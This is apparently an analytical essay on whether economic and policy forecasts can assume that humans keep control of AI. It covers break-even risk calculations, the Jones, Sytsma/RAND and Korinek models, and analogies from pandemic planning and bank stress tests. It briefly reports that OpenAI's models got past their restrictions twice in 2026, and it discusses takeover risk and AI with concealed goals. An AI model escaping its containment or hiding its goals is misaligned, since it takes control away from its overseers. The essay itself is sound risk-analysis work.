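People who follow the field closely also have trouble with short-term forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to her original forecast, but on a new and harder set of tasks.

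The doubling time seems to be more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time, the horizons would still grow by a factor of between eight and thirteen a year. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, but this bias remains untested.

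A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models are well past that range of almost equal difficulty, so their recent gains were presumably harder to achieve.

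The more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This gives the defenders some support, because if AI changes real workplaces more slowly than it improves on benchmarks, twelve months may still be a short time for an office or a school.

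Time horizons measure capability, and more capable systems need not be less controllable. Safeguards can also improve quickly. But controllability at OpenAI got worse and then better within a single budget year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it changes slowly. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI's models got past their restrictions at least twice, and the company rebuilt much of its containment. Axios also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

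So the test should be how much of what a study depends on is already settled, not how many months it covers. A study of AI tutors in next year's classrooms can assume control because schools will mostly use models that companies have already released, under contracts the schools may have already signed. A forecast of when OpenAI would release its next models, over the same twelve months, could not safely have assumed control. A short horizon does help against the worst outcomes, since a permanent loss of control is less likely within one year than within twenty. It does much less to protect a forecast from the ordinary lapses that lead a company to pause or a customer to cancel.

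### Going through the inputs

An author can test for separability by listing the inputs to her study and asking which of them would change if control weakened. For a study of national income in 2035, the list might begin like this:

| Input | Would it change if control weakened? |
|---|---|
| Working-age population | Hardly, short of a catastrophe |
| Speed of AI progress | Yes: down if developers pause, up if they race and skip safety work |
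| Share of firms using AI | Yes: down if customers lose trust, but perhaps not if nobody notices |
| Share of tasks AI does without human review | Yes: down, if firms know about the problem |
| Cost of running AI | Yes: up, because of monitoring and containment |
| AI regulation | Probably stricter, though this depends on who governs |

"Weakened" is a better word for this purpose than "lost". A total loss of control would change nearly every input, including the population, so the author would learn little by asking about it, but she can give specific answers about a year with three more incidents like those of 2026.

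An input that doesn't depend on whether people keep control needs no adjustment. For each of the others, she needs to know whether her number already assumes control. Suppose she took the speed of AI progress from a survey. If the respondents assumed that people stay in control, she should leave the number alone, because adjusting it would count the same effect twice. If they averaged over futures with and without control, she can ask the experts how likely people are to keep control if progress is rapid and if it is slow, then repeat the calculation that turned 50% into 42%. She needs to estimate linked inputs such as adoption, autonomy and speed jointly, because they also affect one another and separate corrections would overlap.

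Sometimes nobody can supply those probabilities. The author can then keep her original inputs, state that the study imposes control, explain how it does so, and list the inputs she would expect to differ if people had actually kept control of AI.

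## Testing whether the assumption changes the decision

A study can contain a wrong number without leading its reader to the wrong choice. If the control assumption makes a ministry's growth forecast 5% too high, the error may not matter when the ministry only wants to know which of two job programs works better. The argument from relevance depends on such cases, and simple algebra shows when it holds.

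### When the excluded case cancels out

Suppose a minister has to choose between options A and B. Let U(A) be the value of A if people keep control of AI, and K the value of whatever remains if they lose it. In this section p is the chance of losing control, whereas in the earlier formulas it was the chance of keeping it. The expected value of A is

V(A) = (1 − p) · U(A) + p · K

and the expected value of B is the same with U(B) in place of U(A). Subtracting one from the other gives

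V(A) − V(B) = (1 − p) · [U(A) − U(B)]

K has dropped out. Unless people are certain to lose control, 1 − p is positive, so A beats B exactly when it beats B in a study that assumes control. A minister who puts the risk at 1% should choose the same option as one who puts it at 90%. This is useful because experts disagree widely about p.

The cancellation works only if p and K are the same for both options. Choosing between two ways of teaching fractions almost certainly doesn't change the chance of losing control. Choosing between two rules about how much of the power grid AI agents may run without supervision probably does, because a loss of control depends partly on the access people give AI systems.

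K is the same for both options if the choice doesn't affect how much people have left after control fails. The worst outcomes meet this condition most easily. If everybody dies, the design of the country's unemployment benefits no longer matters. But whether its hospitals still employ nurses who can work without AI may matter a lot if the country survives a bounded loss of control.

Timing also affects K, because people keep the benefits they enjoyed before control failed. Suppose program A brings benefits worth 110 in the 2040s, while program B costs the same and brings 100 before 2030. A study that assumes control would favor A. But if people might lose control in the 2030s, with probability p, and that would wipe out all of A's benefits, then A is worth only 110 · (1 − p), which is less than 100 once p exceeds about 9%.

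Few real choices meet both conditions exactly, so it helps to know how large a violation the ranking can survive. If K is the same for both options but A carries a risk p(A) and B a risk p(B), then

V(A) − V(B) = (1 − p(B)) · [U(A) − U(B)] − [p(A) − p(B)] · [U(A) − K]

The last part is the extra risk from choosing A, multiplied by what people would lose. If B carries no risk at all, the two options are equally good when the risk of A equals

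p* = [U(A) − U(B)] / [U(A) − K]

This is the break-even probability. It is high when A is far better than B, and very low when A is only slightly better and a loss of control would destroy almost everything.

### Why a safety budget always depends on p

Even a minister whose programs all meet both conditions has to divide money between those programs and AI safety. Safety work is supposed to lower p, so p depends on how she divides the money.

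Suppose that another million dollars of safety work would remove a fraction e of the remaining risk, and that another million for retraining would add r to the value of a future in which people keep control. The safety money is then worth e · p · (U − K), and the retraining money is worth (1 − p) · r. Safety work is the better use of the next million if

e · (U − K) · p / (1 − p) > r

The minister can therefore rank ten retraining programs without knowing p, but she can't decide how much to spend on the ten together.

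The Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how strongly the answer depends on p in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He considers a single risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. In his central case, spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a year's national income would eliminate a quarter of it. He values an American life at $10 million, roughly as US agencies do, and gives no weight to future generations.

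| Risk of extinction without any safety spending | Best share of national income to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | nothing |

Most people would call all four of these risks small, but the best budget ranges from nothing to almost a quarter of the economy. It also depends on how effective the spending is. If spending a year's national income removed only a fifth of the removable risk, the best share at a 1% risk would fall from 15.8% to 7.2%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with random values for the uncertain inputs. The best share averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, so a finance ministry shouldn't adopt any of these percentages. But it can't avoid the question by assuming that p is zero, because that assumption makes the best safety budget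 zero.

### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma's study for RAND starts from the policy question of whether to speed up autonomous AI for its benefits or restrict AI to a tool to guard against catastrophe, a choice that plainly affects p. In his "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", safe and aligned AI systems do whole jobs on their own and can copy themselves.

Both worlds follow a standard growth model:

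output = capital^0.35 × (technology × labor)^0.65

Labor consists only of human workers in Tool World, but in Agent World it also includes AI agents, each of which does the work of one to ten people. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of its income on this hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of the 2025 level. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also let each unit of hardware support more agents.

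In the model, technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. An AI tool makes a human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. An AI agent can replace between one and twenty researchers, so the number of people who can do research no longer limits Agent World. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing each uncertain number at random from its range.

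| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth, mean of simulations | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Average annual growth, median simulation | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| National income in 2045, where 1 is an economy without AI | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The mean gap in growth is thus 3.8 percentage points a year and the median gap is 2.6. By 2045 Agent World's income is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's. A few simulations with explosive growth account for much of that difference. If both economies grew at their median rates, Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as large. In about 2% of the simulations Tool World comes out slightly ahead, because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

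Sytsma's result depends most on how many agents a unit of hardware can support. His range for that number spans a factor of a thousand, and he calls it highly speculative. His model leaves out unemployment, rival countries and catastrophes, and it assumes that agents can replace people perfectly in any job. He thinks these simplifications probably make AI agents look better than they should. He also says that even a small chance of catastrophic failure might lead a rational government to hold AI back.

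Sytsma also calculates how large Tool World's other benefits, such as safety and stability, would have to be to make up for its lower income through 2045. They would have to be worth a one-time sum of 1.2 times annual national income for a very risk-averse planner, or 2.8 times for one who hardly minds risk. Sytsma considers this a relatively low bar if the alternative might be human extinction. The sum is small next to an economy 3.6 times as large because most of the gap opens late and he discounts the future at 8% a year, so a dollar in 2045 counts for about 21 cents today.

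This handles an excluded case well, since a reader with her own view of p can compare it with the required benefits. Sytsma's figures on timing are easier to misuse. He estimates that if AI agents could replicate themselves one year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60% of a year's national income. He then calculates that safety measures causing a delay of about two years or more would cost more than the 1.2 years of income that the very risk-averse planner requires. But the main reason to delay is to lower p, and Sytsma notes that his calculation doesn't count the harm that rushing might do to safety work.

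A rough calculation shows how much that omission could matter. Sytsma's figures imply that Agent World's discounted income through 2045 is worth about 15 years of present income, against about 12 for Tool World. If losing control would destroy all of Agent World's income, then bringing the agents forward by a year does more harm than good once it raises p by more than 0.6/15, or about four percentage points.

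### How much risk would Agent World be worth?

The following illustration is not RAND's. Let Tool World be worth 1 and carry no risk of losing control, and let Agent World be worth 3.6 if people keep control and nothing if they lose it. If value is linear, meaning that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, the break-even probability is

p* = (3.6 − 1) / (3.6 − 0) = 72%

So a planner who thinks this way should build Agent World even if she expects to lose everything in seven cases out of ten. Most people would reject that gamble, probably because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before, just as a second car is worth less to a family than the first.

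Economists often use logarithmic value instead, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this planner would accept no risk at all if failure left nothing. Suppose it leaves 1% of Tool World's output. Then

p* = ln 3.6 / (ln 3.6 − ln 0.01) = 1.28 / 5.89 ≈ 22%

The 1% is arbitrary, and the break-even probability depends a good deal on it. That probability would be 36% if failure left 10% of Tool World's output, and 12% if failure left 0.01%.

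Even 22% is too high for the logarithmic planner. A few simulations with explosive growth raise the average income to 3.6, but she gets little extra value from them, so she should average the logarithm of income across the simulations instead. Sytsma's mean growth rates imply that this average is at most 0.73, rather than 1.28, which lowers the break-even probability to about 14%. The linear planner's 72% also drops if she counts the whole period instead of only 2045. Agent World is then worth about 15 years of present income, compared with 12 for the alternative, and a probability of about 19% of losing control at the very start would cancel its advantage.

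All of these figures depend on Tool World being safe, which may be wrong for a country whose rivals build agents anyway. A small country could ban autonomous agents and still face nearly the same p, because the dangerous systems would be running somewhere else. The control assumption would then distort its decision less, at least as far as p is concerned. This reasoning doesn't apply to the United States and China, because their choices probably change p. Sytsma's model has only one economy, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

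### Jones's AI dilemma

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) includes the risk in its model from the start. In the simplest version, society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. The best time to stop is when the multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

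With logarithmic value, the multiple rises slowly. At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists measure how quickly extra income loses its value with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 0 for linear value and 1 for logarithmic value. At a coefficient of 2, society would stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, society shouldn't run the AI at all at a coefficient of 1 or 2. Jones says he made up both yearly risk figures for illustration.

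His second version avoids having to guess the risk. Society either adopts the AI, facing a single chance of extinction, or does without it and grows at 2% a year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (value without AI) / (value with AI)

This is the break-even probability again, with K set at zero. The table gives Jones's results, first for AI that only raises growth to 10% and then for AI that also halves the death rate. The last column applies his way of valuing life to the illustration above, in which Agent World has 3.6 times Tool World's income, and isn't from either economist.

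| Risk aversion | Jones: faster growth | Jones: faster growth and half the death rate | Illustration with 3.6 times the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 18% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 11% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 7% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or more, no amount of money can raise a person's wellbeing above a fixed limit. Even infinite consumption would therefore raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. The illustration gives a higher figure than 4.9% partly because it compares the two worlds in a single year, while in Jones's model people without AI also keep getting richer.

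Longer lives change the acceptable risk much more than extra income does. A lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both give people more years to live, so a gain in one can directly make up for a loss in the other. A study of Agent World that left out medicine could therefore underestimate the acceptable risk. Poorer people might also accept more risk than richer people, since extra income would help them more.

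The break-even probabilities from these calculations range from about 2% to 72%, and serious estimates of p fall on both sides of most of them. So a government can't choose between Tool World and Agent World based on a study that assumes control. It needs a view on p and on how much it values getting richer.

### Retraining or income support by 2030

The control assumption does much less harm to a labor ministry choosing between retraining displaced workers and supporting their incomes. The ministry might use the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues, including Charles Jones, published in September 2026 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. This time, Jones and his colleagues leave out catastrophic risks.

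In the model, every job consists of tasks. AI takes over some and helps people with others. Displaced office workers and professionals then have to look for work elsewhere. The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it and how hard it is to change occupation.

| United States in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of suitable work for which firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
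| National income compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, the total pay of cognitive workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) is 31% lower than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of national income, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would make up the loss.

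The scenarios don't rank retraining against income support, but they suggest what the ranking depends on. With unemployment at 3.9%, there are jobs for retrained people to move into. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) warns that retraining and job matching may fail to restore full employment if AI can replace human labor across most of the economy. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes expanded unemployment insurance the priority in a scenario with 10% unemployment. The ministry can also use ordinary evidence about what works, such as Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, which combines 56 randomized American studies. Neither the scenarios nor this evidence requires an estimate of p.

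But the ranking holds only if neither program changes p or K, and a labor program would most likely affect p by changing how fast firms adopt AI. The model can't show such an effect, because Korinek and colleagues set the path of adoption in advance for each scenario. Workers with a guaranteed income might resist automation less, so firms would hand more work to AI sooner. Retraining could also speed adoption if it teaches people to use AI. But it could also teach them to notice when an AI system is going wrong, which would make humans less likely to lose control gradually through overreliance.

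Even a very small effect on p would be enough to change the decision. Suppose one program leaves the average person better off than another would by 1% of her consumption for four years, or 4% of one year's consumption. Jones values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. If losing control means death, the better program loses its advantage once it adds 0.04/180, or about one in 4,500, to the risk of losing control. No labor economist can show that a retraining scheme adds less risk than that.

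The defenders can reply that if the ministry has no idea which program would speed up adoption more, its best estimate of the difference in p is zero, and the ranking does not change. An effect too small to measure matters only if there is some reason to expect it to favor one program. This reply seems right for a simple choice between retraining and income support.

The ministry should still check when each program's benefits arrive and how likely humans are to lose control of AI during that time. Income support helps people at once, while retraining costs money now and brings benefits over a career. A high chance of losing control within that career would count against retraining, as in the example of the two programs worth 110 and 100.

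The ministry should also weight the scenarios carefully, because Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities and it has to supply its own. According to *Anthropic又发文* (鲍, 2026), the extreme scenario would usually require rapid adoption and AI that can improve itself. People may be less likely to keep control in such a world, so a study that assumes control should give that scenario less weight, just as the chance of rapid progress fell from 50% to 42% in the earlier example. Suppose that retraining is better by 10 if progress is slow, and that income support is better by 12 if it is rapid. With a 50% chance of rapid progress, income support is better by 1 on average. With a 42% chance, retraining is better by about 0.8. So the wrong weights can reverse the decision even when neither program affects p or K.

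The case changes if the ministry, or the government it belongs to, also tries to influence how fast AI spreads. Peter McCrory, one of the co-authors, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that "we have agency over which future is likely to materialize." A government may also be tempted to speed up adoption because, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), this could bring in a lot of extra tax revenue for workers whom AI has hurt. It could encourage rapid adoption and pay for income support with the revenue, or pay for the same support with a tax on AI use, which would slow adoption. The two plans might send identical checks to the same workers, but they would probably lead to different values of p.

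Less is at stake than in RAND's comparison, and the risk worth taking is also smaller. In 2030, national income is about 22% higher in the extreme scenario than in the substantial one. If the substantial scenario carried no risk and losing control would leave nothing, the break-even probability of losing control in the extreme scenario would be about 18% if value is proportional to income, and about 3% with Jones's way of valuing life and a risk aversion of 2. Part of the 22% comes from more capable AI rather than faster adoption, so a government that could only speed up adoption should accept even less risk.

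## Checking that another body covers the excluded case

To choose between faster and slower AI development, a government needs a view on p, the chance of losing control, but not every ministry has to form its own. A labor ministry's staff know about wages and training, and the ministry could leave p to specialists in AI systems.

### The case for leaving control to specialists

Division of labor is a good argument for letting a study leave the excluded case to another body. A legislature gives each ministry a task and a budget, and holds its minister responsible for that task. A labor economist who spends a month reading about alignment will probably still estimate how likely AI is to stay under human control less well than a safety researcher could have done for her in an afternoon, and nobody will have done her work on wages that month.

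Duplication can do harm beyond wasting time. If twelve departments each estimate p, the cabinet may receive twelve different numbers. The same plan to speed up AI will look better coming from a department that puts the risk at 1% than from one that puts it at 20%. Once a finance ministry publishes a figure for p, people will quote it as official, however little work went into it.

The task has no natural end, either. An official who adds loss of control to a wage forecast will soon hear that she should also add a great war and an engineered pandemic. Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that coordinated Britain's emergency planning from 2016 to 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it was unreasonable to plan for everything that could happen, and that her office "did not realistically have the capacity" to prepare several pandemic scenarios (Hallett 2024, *Module 1 report*). In *Seven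 County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court complained that demands for ever more analysis of remote effects had delayed projects from railroads to wind turbines and kept others from starting.

A reader can accept this argument without believing that AI is safe. Someone who puts p at 30% may still want labor economists to study labor, just as someone who expects a war still wants school inspectors to inspect schools rather than plan air defenses.

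### Forethought's choice of topics

Researchers use the same argument to decide what to work on. Forethought, a small research group that studies how to handle a rapid transition to superintelligent AI, mostly favors problems other than alignment because it thinks they are especially neglected. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains the group's reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade and to bring a series of "grand challenges", including new bioweapons, swarms of insect-sized drones, dictators with automated armies, and disputes over the rights of digital minds. Some of these would arrive before any aligned superintelligence could help, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only before it arrives. They therefore reject the "all or nothing" view, on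 which people either fail to align AI and lose everything, or succeed and let AI solve their other problems.

AI takeover is the first challenge they describe. They treat it briefly because others, including Carlsmith, have already discussed it at length, and they refer readers to that work. But they write that there are reasonable arguments for expecting a takeover by default, that leading experts consider the risk substantial, and that the subject is "still much more neglected than it should be".

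Referring readers to another body that covers the excluded case is a good way to leave it out, since they know what is missing and where to find it. But researchers can use a topic's neglectedness only to decide where another year of work would do the most good, not what to assume in that work. A demographer may leave the study of plague to doctors, but her population figures must still account for plague deaths.

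The distinction matters most when researchers recommend policies. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties in several democratic countries to keep access to frontier AI, so that no single country or company gains extreme power. They also want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI. Both proposals may be right, but either could raise p, because more developers might mean more racing and wider use in government would give AI systems more access. Spreading access might also lower p, for instance by letting more outsiders find flaws in the systems. Somebody who studies takeover should check these proposals before a government adopts them.

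### What the argument requires

A ministry can rely on the division of labor if three things are true:

- a named body actually studies the futures in which people lose control;
- that body's results use the same dates and the same levels of AI capability as the ministry's;
- somebody joins the two sets of results before the government decides.

The body that a study names may cover only part of the excluded case. An institute that tests models for dangerous abilities may have little to say about a gradual, passive loss of control. Such a loss depends on how firms and ministries use AI, which is closer to an economist's subject. The institute and the economists may each assume that the other is studying it.

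Mismatched dates can reverse a decision. Suppose a program to speed up AI agents would bring benefits worth 10 if people keep control, while losing control would cost 100. The safety institute says the program adds a 1% risk. The program is then worth

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9

and the ministry goes ahead. But the institute meant the risk in the next year, and the ministry's benefits arrive only after fifteen years. If the program adds 1% in every year, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%, and the program is worth

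0.86 × 10 − 0.14 × 100 = −5.4

Neither office has made a mistake in its own field. The risk also probably wouldn't stay at 1% a year, because the institute tested today's models, while the benefits the ministry expects depend on much more capable ones.

The two offices can't combine their results just by multiplying their numbers. The institute can't estimate p for 2040 without knowing how many companies will let AI agents run unsupervised by then, and the economists forecast that number. The offices therefore have to exchange information in both directions, probably more than once. They may have little time to do this if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, with the Cuban Missile Crisis over in 31 hours, too quickly for a committee that meets every quarter to respond.

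### Who studies loss of control now

Britain partly meets each requirement. Its AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced AI models and studies how people might lose control of them. The institute and the department worked with the Government Office for Science on the 2030 scenarios, some of which include failures of control. The office wants all departments to use these scenarios as a "shared baseline", so a transport plan and a benefits plan can refer to the same year and the same levels of capability. An annex summarizes the capability paths for teams that want to write their own narrower scenarios.

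The work of connecting the scenarios to each policy area is less complete. The office asks each policy team to work out what a scenario would mean for its own area, and offers to help. A team may find that its plan works in four scenarios and fails in the one where AI systems have concealed goals, but the scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the team can't tell how much to worry about that. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so they offer little to somebody forecasting pensions in 2045. Someone at the center of government, perhaps in the Treasury or the Cabinet Office, would still have to combine the departments' answers.

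In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, emphasizing national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while the Congressional Budget Office includes AI in its productivity forecasts. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office oversees the makers of general-purpose models, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess the risk of losing control of their models. Other parts of the Commission forecast the economy.

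It is much less clear who, if anyone, combines the two kinds of work in Washington or Brussels. An author there shouldn't conclude that someone does just because both offices exist. If she can't name the person who will see both results before the decision, she should assume that nobody will.

### The missing plan for SARS

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain divided responsibility for emergencies much as recommended in the argument. Each risk had a lead department, and the Department of Health and Social Care led on pandemics.

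Baroness Hallett, who chaired the Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that this model was fundamentally unsuited to emergencies that involve the whole of government. Several of her reasons concern coordination between departments. The health department might have wanted health facilities at the border, but the Home Office would have had to build them. It might also have wanted to support the incomes of people and firms during an outbreak, but the Treasury could reasonably have objected to the cost. Health officials had no power to settle either question. A government review in 2022 also found that the model could stall in novel crises that didn't fit any one department, with departments sometimes reluctant to take responsibility and the Cabinet Office sometimes reluctant to give it up. A loss of control over AI wouldn't fit neatly into one department either.

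The national risk assessments described just two infectious disease emergencies, each with a single "reasonable worst-case scenario":

| Year of assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The right-hand column is based on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. In 2019 the planners assumed that basic contact tracing would bring such an outbreak under control, then prepared for the small outbreak that would follow. This is very close to the control assumption. None of the assessments included a new disease other than influenza that reached pandemic scale. Hallett adds that the assessments didn't always list the assumed countermeasures.

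The assessments also stated repeatedly between 2008 and 2019 that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett's inquiry asked for it, the government produced no UK-wide plan for SARS or any similar disease, and Hallett was not satisfied that one had ever existed. The inquiry received only two interim plans by public health agencies, one from 2003 and one from 2014, and the later one was for internal use. So for more than a decade, anyone who left SARS to the health department was probably relying on a plan that did not exist. An author who says that a safety institute covers loss of control should ask the institute for the study and read it.

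Leaving the question to specialists helps less with AI than it did with pandemics. British planners prepared for a catastrophe, and their plan for 820,000 influenza deaths is of some use against other diseases, whereas a study that assumes control describes no failure at all. Health officials also had many past epidemics to learn from, while safety institutes have no comparable record of lost control to study.

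Hindsight makes Hallett's case look easier than it was, because she knew which disease had struck. She accepts that no government can foresee everything, but argues that a larger coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had recently shown that a coronavirus could cause a serious one. She calls leaving it out a "fundamental error". She recommended that the government abolish the lead-department model for emergencies of this kind and put the Cabinet Office in charge. The UK government has since set up a single Cabinet committee. Such a committee could also coordinate the work on AI if AI were on its agenda.

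### The bank that passed

European bank regulators made the argument more explicitly in 2010 and 2011. They excluded an outcome from their tests partly because other authorities were supposed to prevent it.

A bank stress test estimates how much capital, which absorbs losses, a bank would have left after a severe recession. CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), from the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, covers 91 banks. Seven fell below the threshold, by a total of €3.5 billion. Europe was already in a debt crisis, and investors feared that Greece and other countries might default, or fail to repay their debts. In September CEBS (2010) stated that the adverse scenario had "excluded the possibility of a sovereign default". According to VoxEU's *EU banks and sovereign debt exposures*, it did so because Europe's new rescue fund could meet the main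 troubled countries' funding needs for the two years of the test, which made a default virtually impossible. The test did mark down the government bonds that banks held for trading, but banks held most of their government bonds in another category, the banking book.

In 2011 the committee's successor, the European Banking Authority, went further by requiring banks to set money aside against government bonds in the banking book too, though still without assuming a default. Its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) acknowledges that the test doesn't capture every outcome of the debt crisis, which was "rightly being handled by relevant fiscal authorities". The scenario was also consistent with the EU's commitment to prevent any member from defaulting. Eight of 90 banks fell short, by a total of €2.5 billion.

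Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, easily passed the stress test. The National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* put its core capital at 10.4% of risk-weighted assets after the imagined recession, more than twice the 5% benchmark. Less than twelve weeks after the results, Dexia came close to collapse. In October the European Commission (2011) temporarily approved Belgium's purchase of Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and in December it authorized Belgium, France and Luxembourg to guarantee up to €45 billion of the remaining group's borrowing. City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reported that Andrea Enria, who chaired the European Banking Authority, told a parliamentary committee that the test had not reassured markets, especially because of how it treated government debt.

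Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reported the European Commission's view that the stress test was sound and that debt markets had deteriorated since July. According to the Mail & Guardian, Dexia's chief executive, Pierre Mariani, told reporters that the bank had never had a problem of solvency, only one of liquidity, meaning that it owned enough to cover its debts but couldn't raise cash quickly enough to pay them. He had an interest in saying so, but the distinction matters because the test measured capital, so Dexia might have passed even if the scenario had included a default.

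But Mariani also blamed the liquidity problem on Dexia's large holdings of government debt. A case study in *Resolution and Restructuring in Europe* likewise finds that the debt crisis caused a large shock to Dexia's liquidity and sharply reduced the market value of its assets. Fear of the excluded event was enough to bring Dexia down before any euro-area government had defaulted. Greece restructured its debt only in March 2012.

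The European Banking Authority's figures show why the omission had looked harmless. Banks in the test held €98.2 billion of Greek government debt, and Greek banks held 67% of it, leaving about €32 billion for the others. Losing half of that would have cost €16 billion, less than 2% of the roughly €1 trillion of core capital in the test. The authority similarly reasoned that the direct losses would fall mainly on Greek banks, but it acknowledged that it had left out indirect effects, such as investors refusing to fund banks elsewhere, and that these "may be more significant".

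A study that assumes AI stays under control can go wrong in the same way. Customers may cancel contracts, and developers may pause training as OpenAI did, long before anyone loses control permanently. A ministry may also find it awkward to publish a scenario in which its own government's AI safety policy has failed, just as a banking regulator could hardly publish one in which the EU broke its promise.

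However, outsiders had an easier job in the bank case, because the regulators published each bank's holdings of government debt, partly so that investors could calculate the effects of a worse crisis themselves. Nobody publishes comparable figures on how much each company depends on AI systems continuing to follow instructions. Three governments were also able to rescue Dexia, whereas after a strict loss of control there might be nobody left who could mount a rescue.

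### A railroad without its oil

The Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling is probably the best official support for an agency that wants to stay within its mandate. The US Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railroads, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. US law requires an environmental impact statement for such a project, and the Board wrote one of more than 3,600 pages, covering wetlands, wildlife and air pollution along the line. The Board noted that the line could lead to more oil drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but didn't fully analyze those effects. An appeals court threw out the approval, largely for that reason.

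The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, although three of the eight justices agreed only with the result. The majority held that the law concerns the project at hand, and that wells and refineries are separate projects even if the railroad foreseeably leads to more of them. Other agencies, not the Board, had authority over drilling and refining. The majority also said that courts should let an agency draw any reasonable and "manageable line". *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes the decision as narrowing the required scope of environmental reviews.

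An economics ministry could make a similar argument, since it doesn't train AI models or decide when companies release them, and another office tests them. It could add that Congress no longer wants studies to try to cover everything, pointing to a 2023 law that limits most environmental impact statements to 150 pages and two years.

However, the Supreme Court of the United States was deciding what a judge may force an agency to do, and it said that this may differ from what the agency should do as good policy. An agency can comply with the law and still give its minister bad advice, but a reviewer of a foresight study wants to know whether its conclusion is sound.

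The division of labor was also more complete in Utah. New oil projects would need approval from other federal, state, local or tribal agencies, so an official who could reject them would consider them before anyone drilled. An AI company usually doesn't need anyone's approval to train a more capable model, so a ministry that leaves the risk to others may be leaving it to an institute that can publish a warning but can't stop the training.

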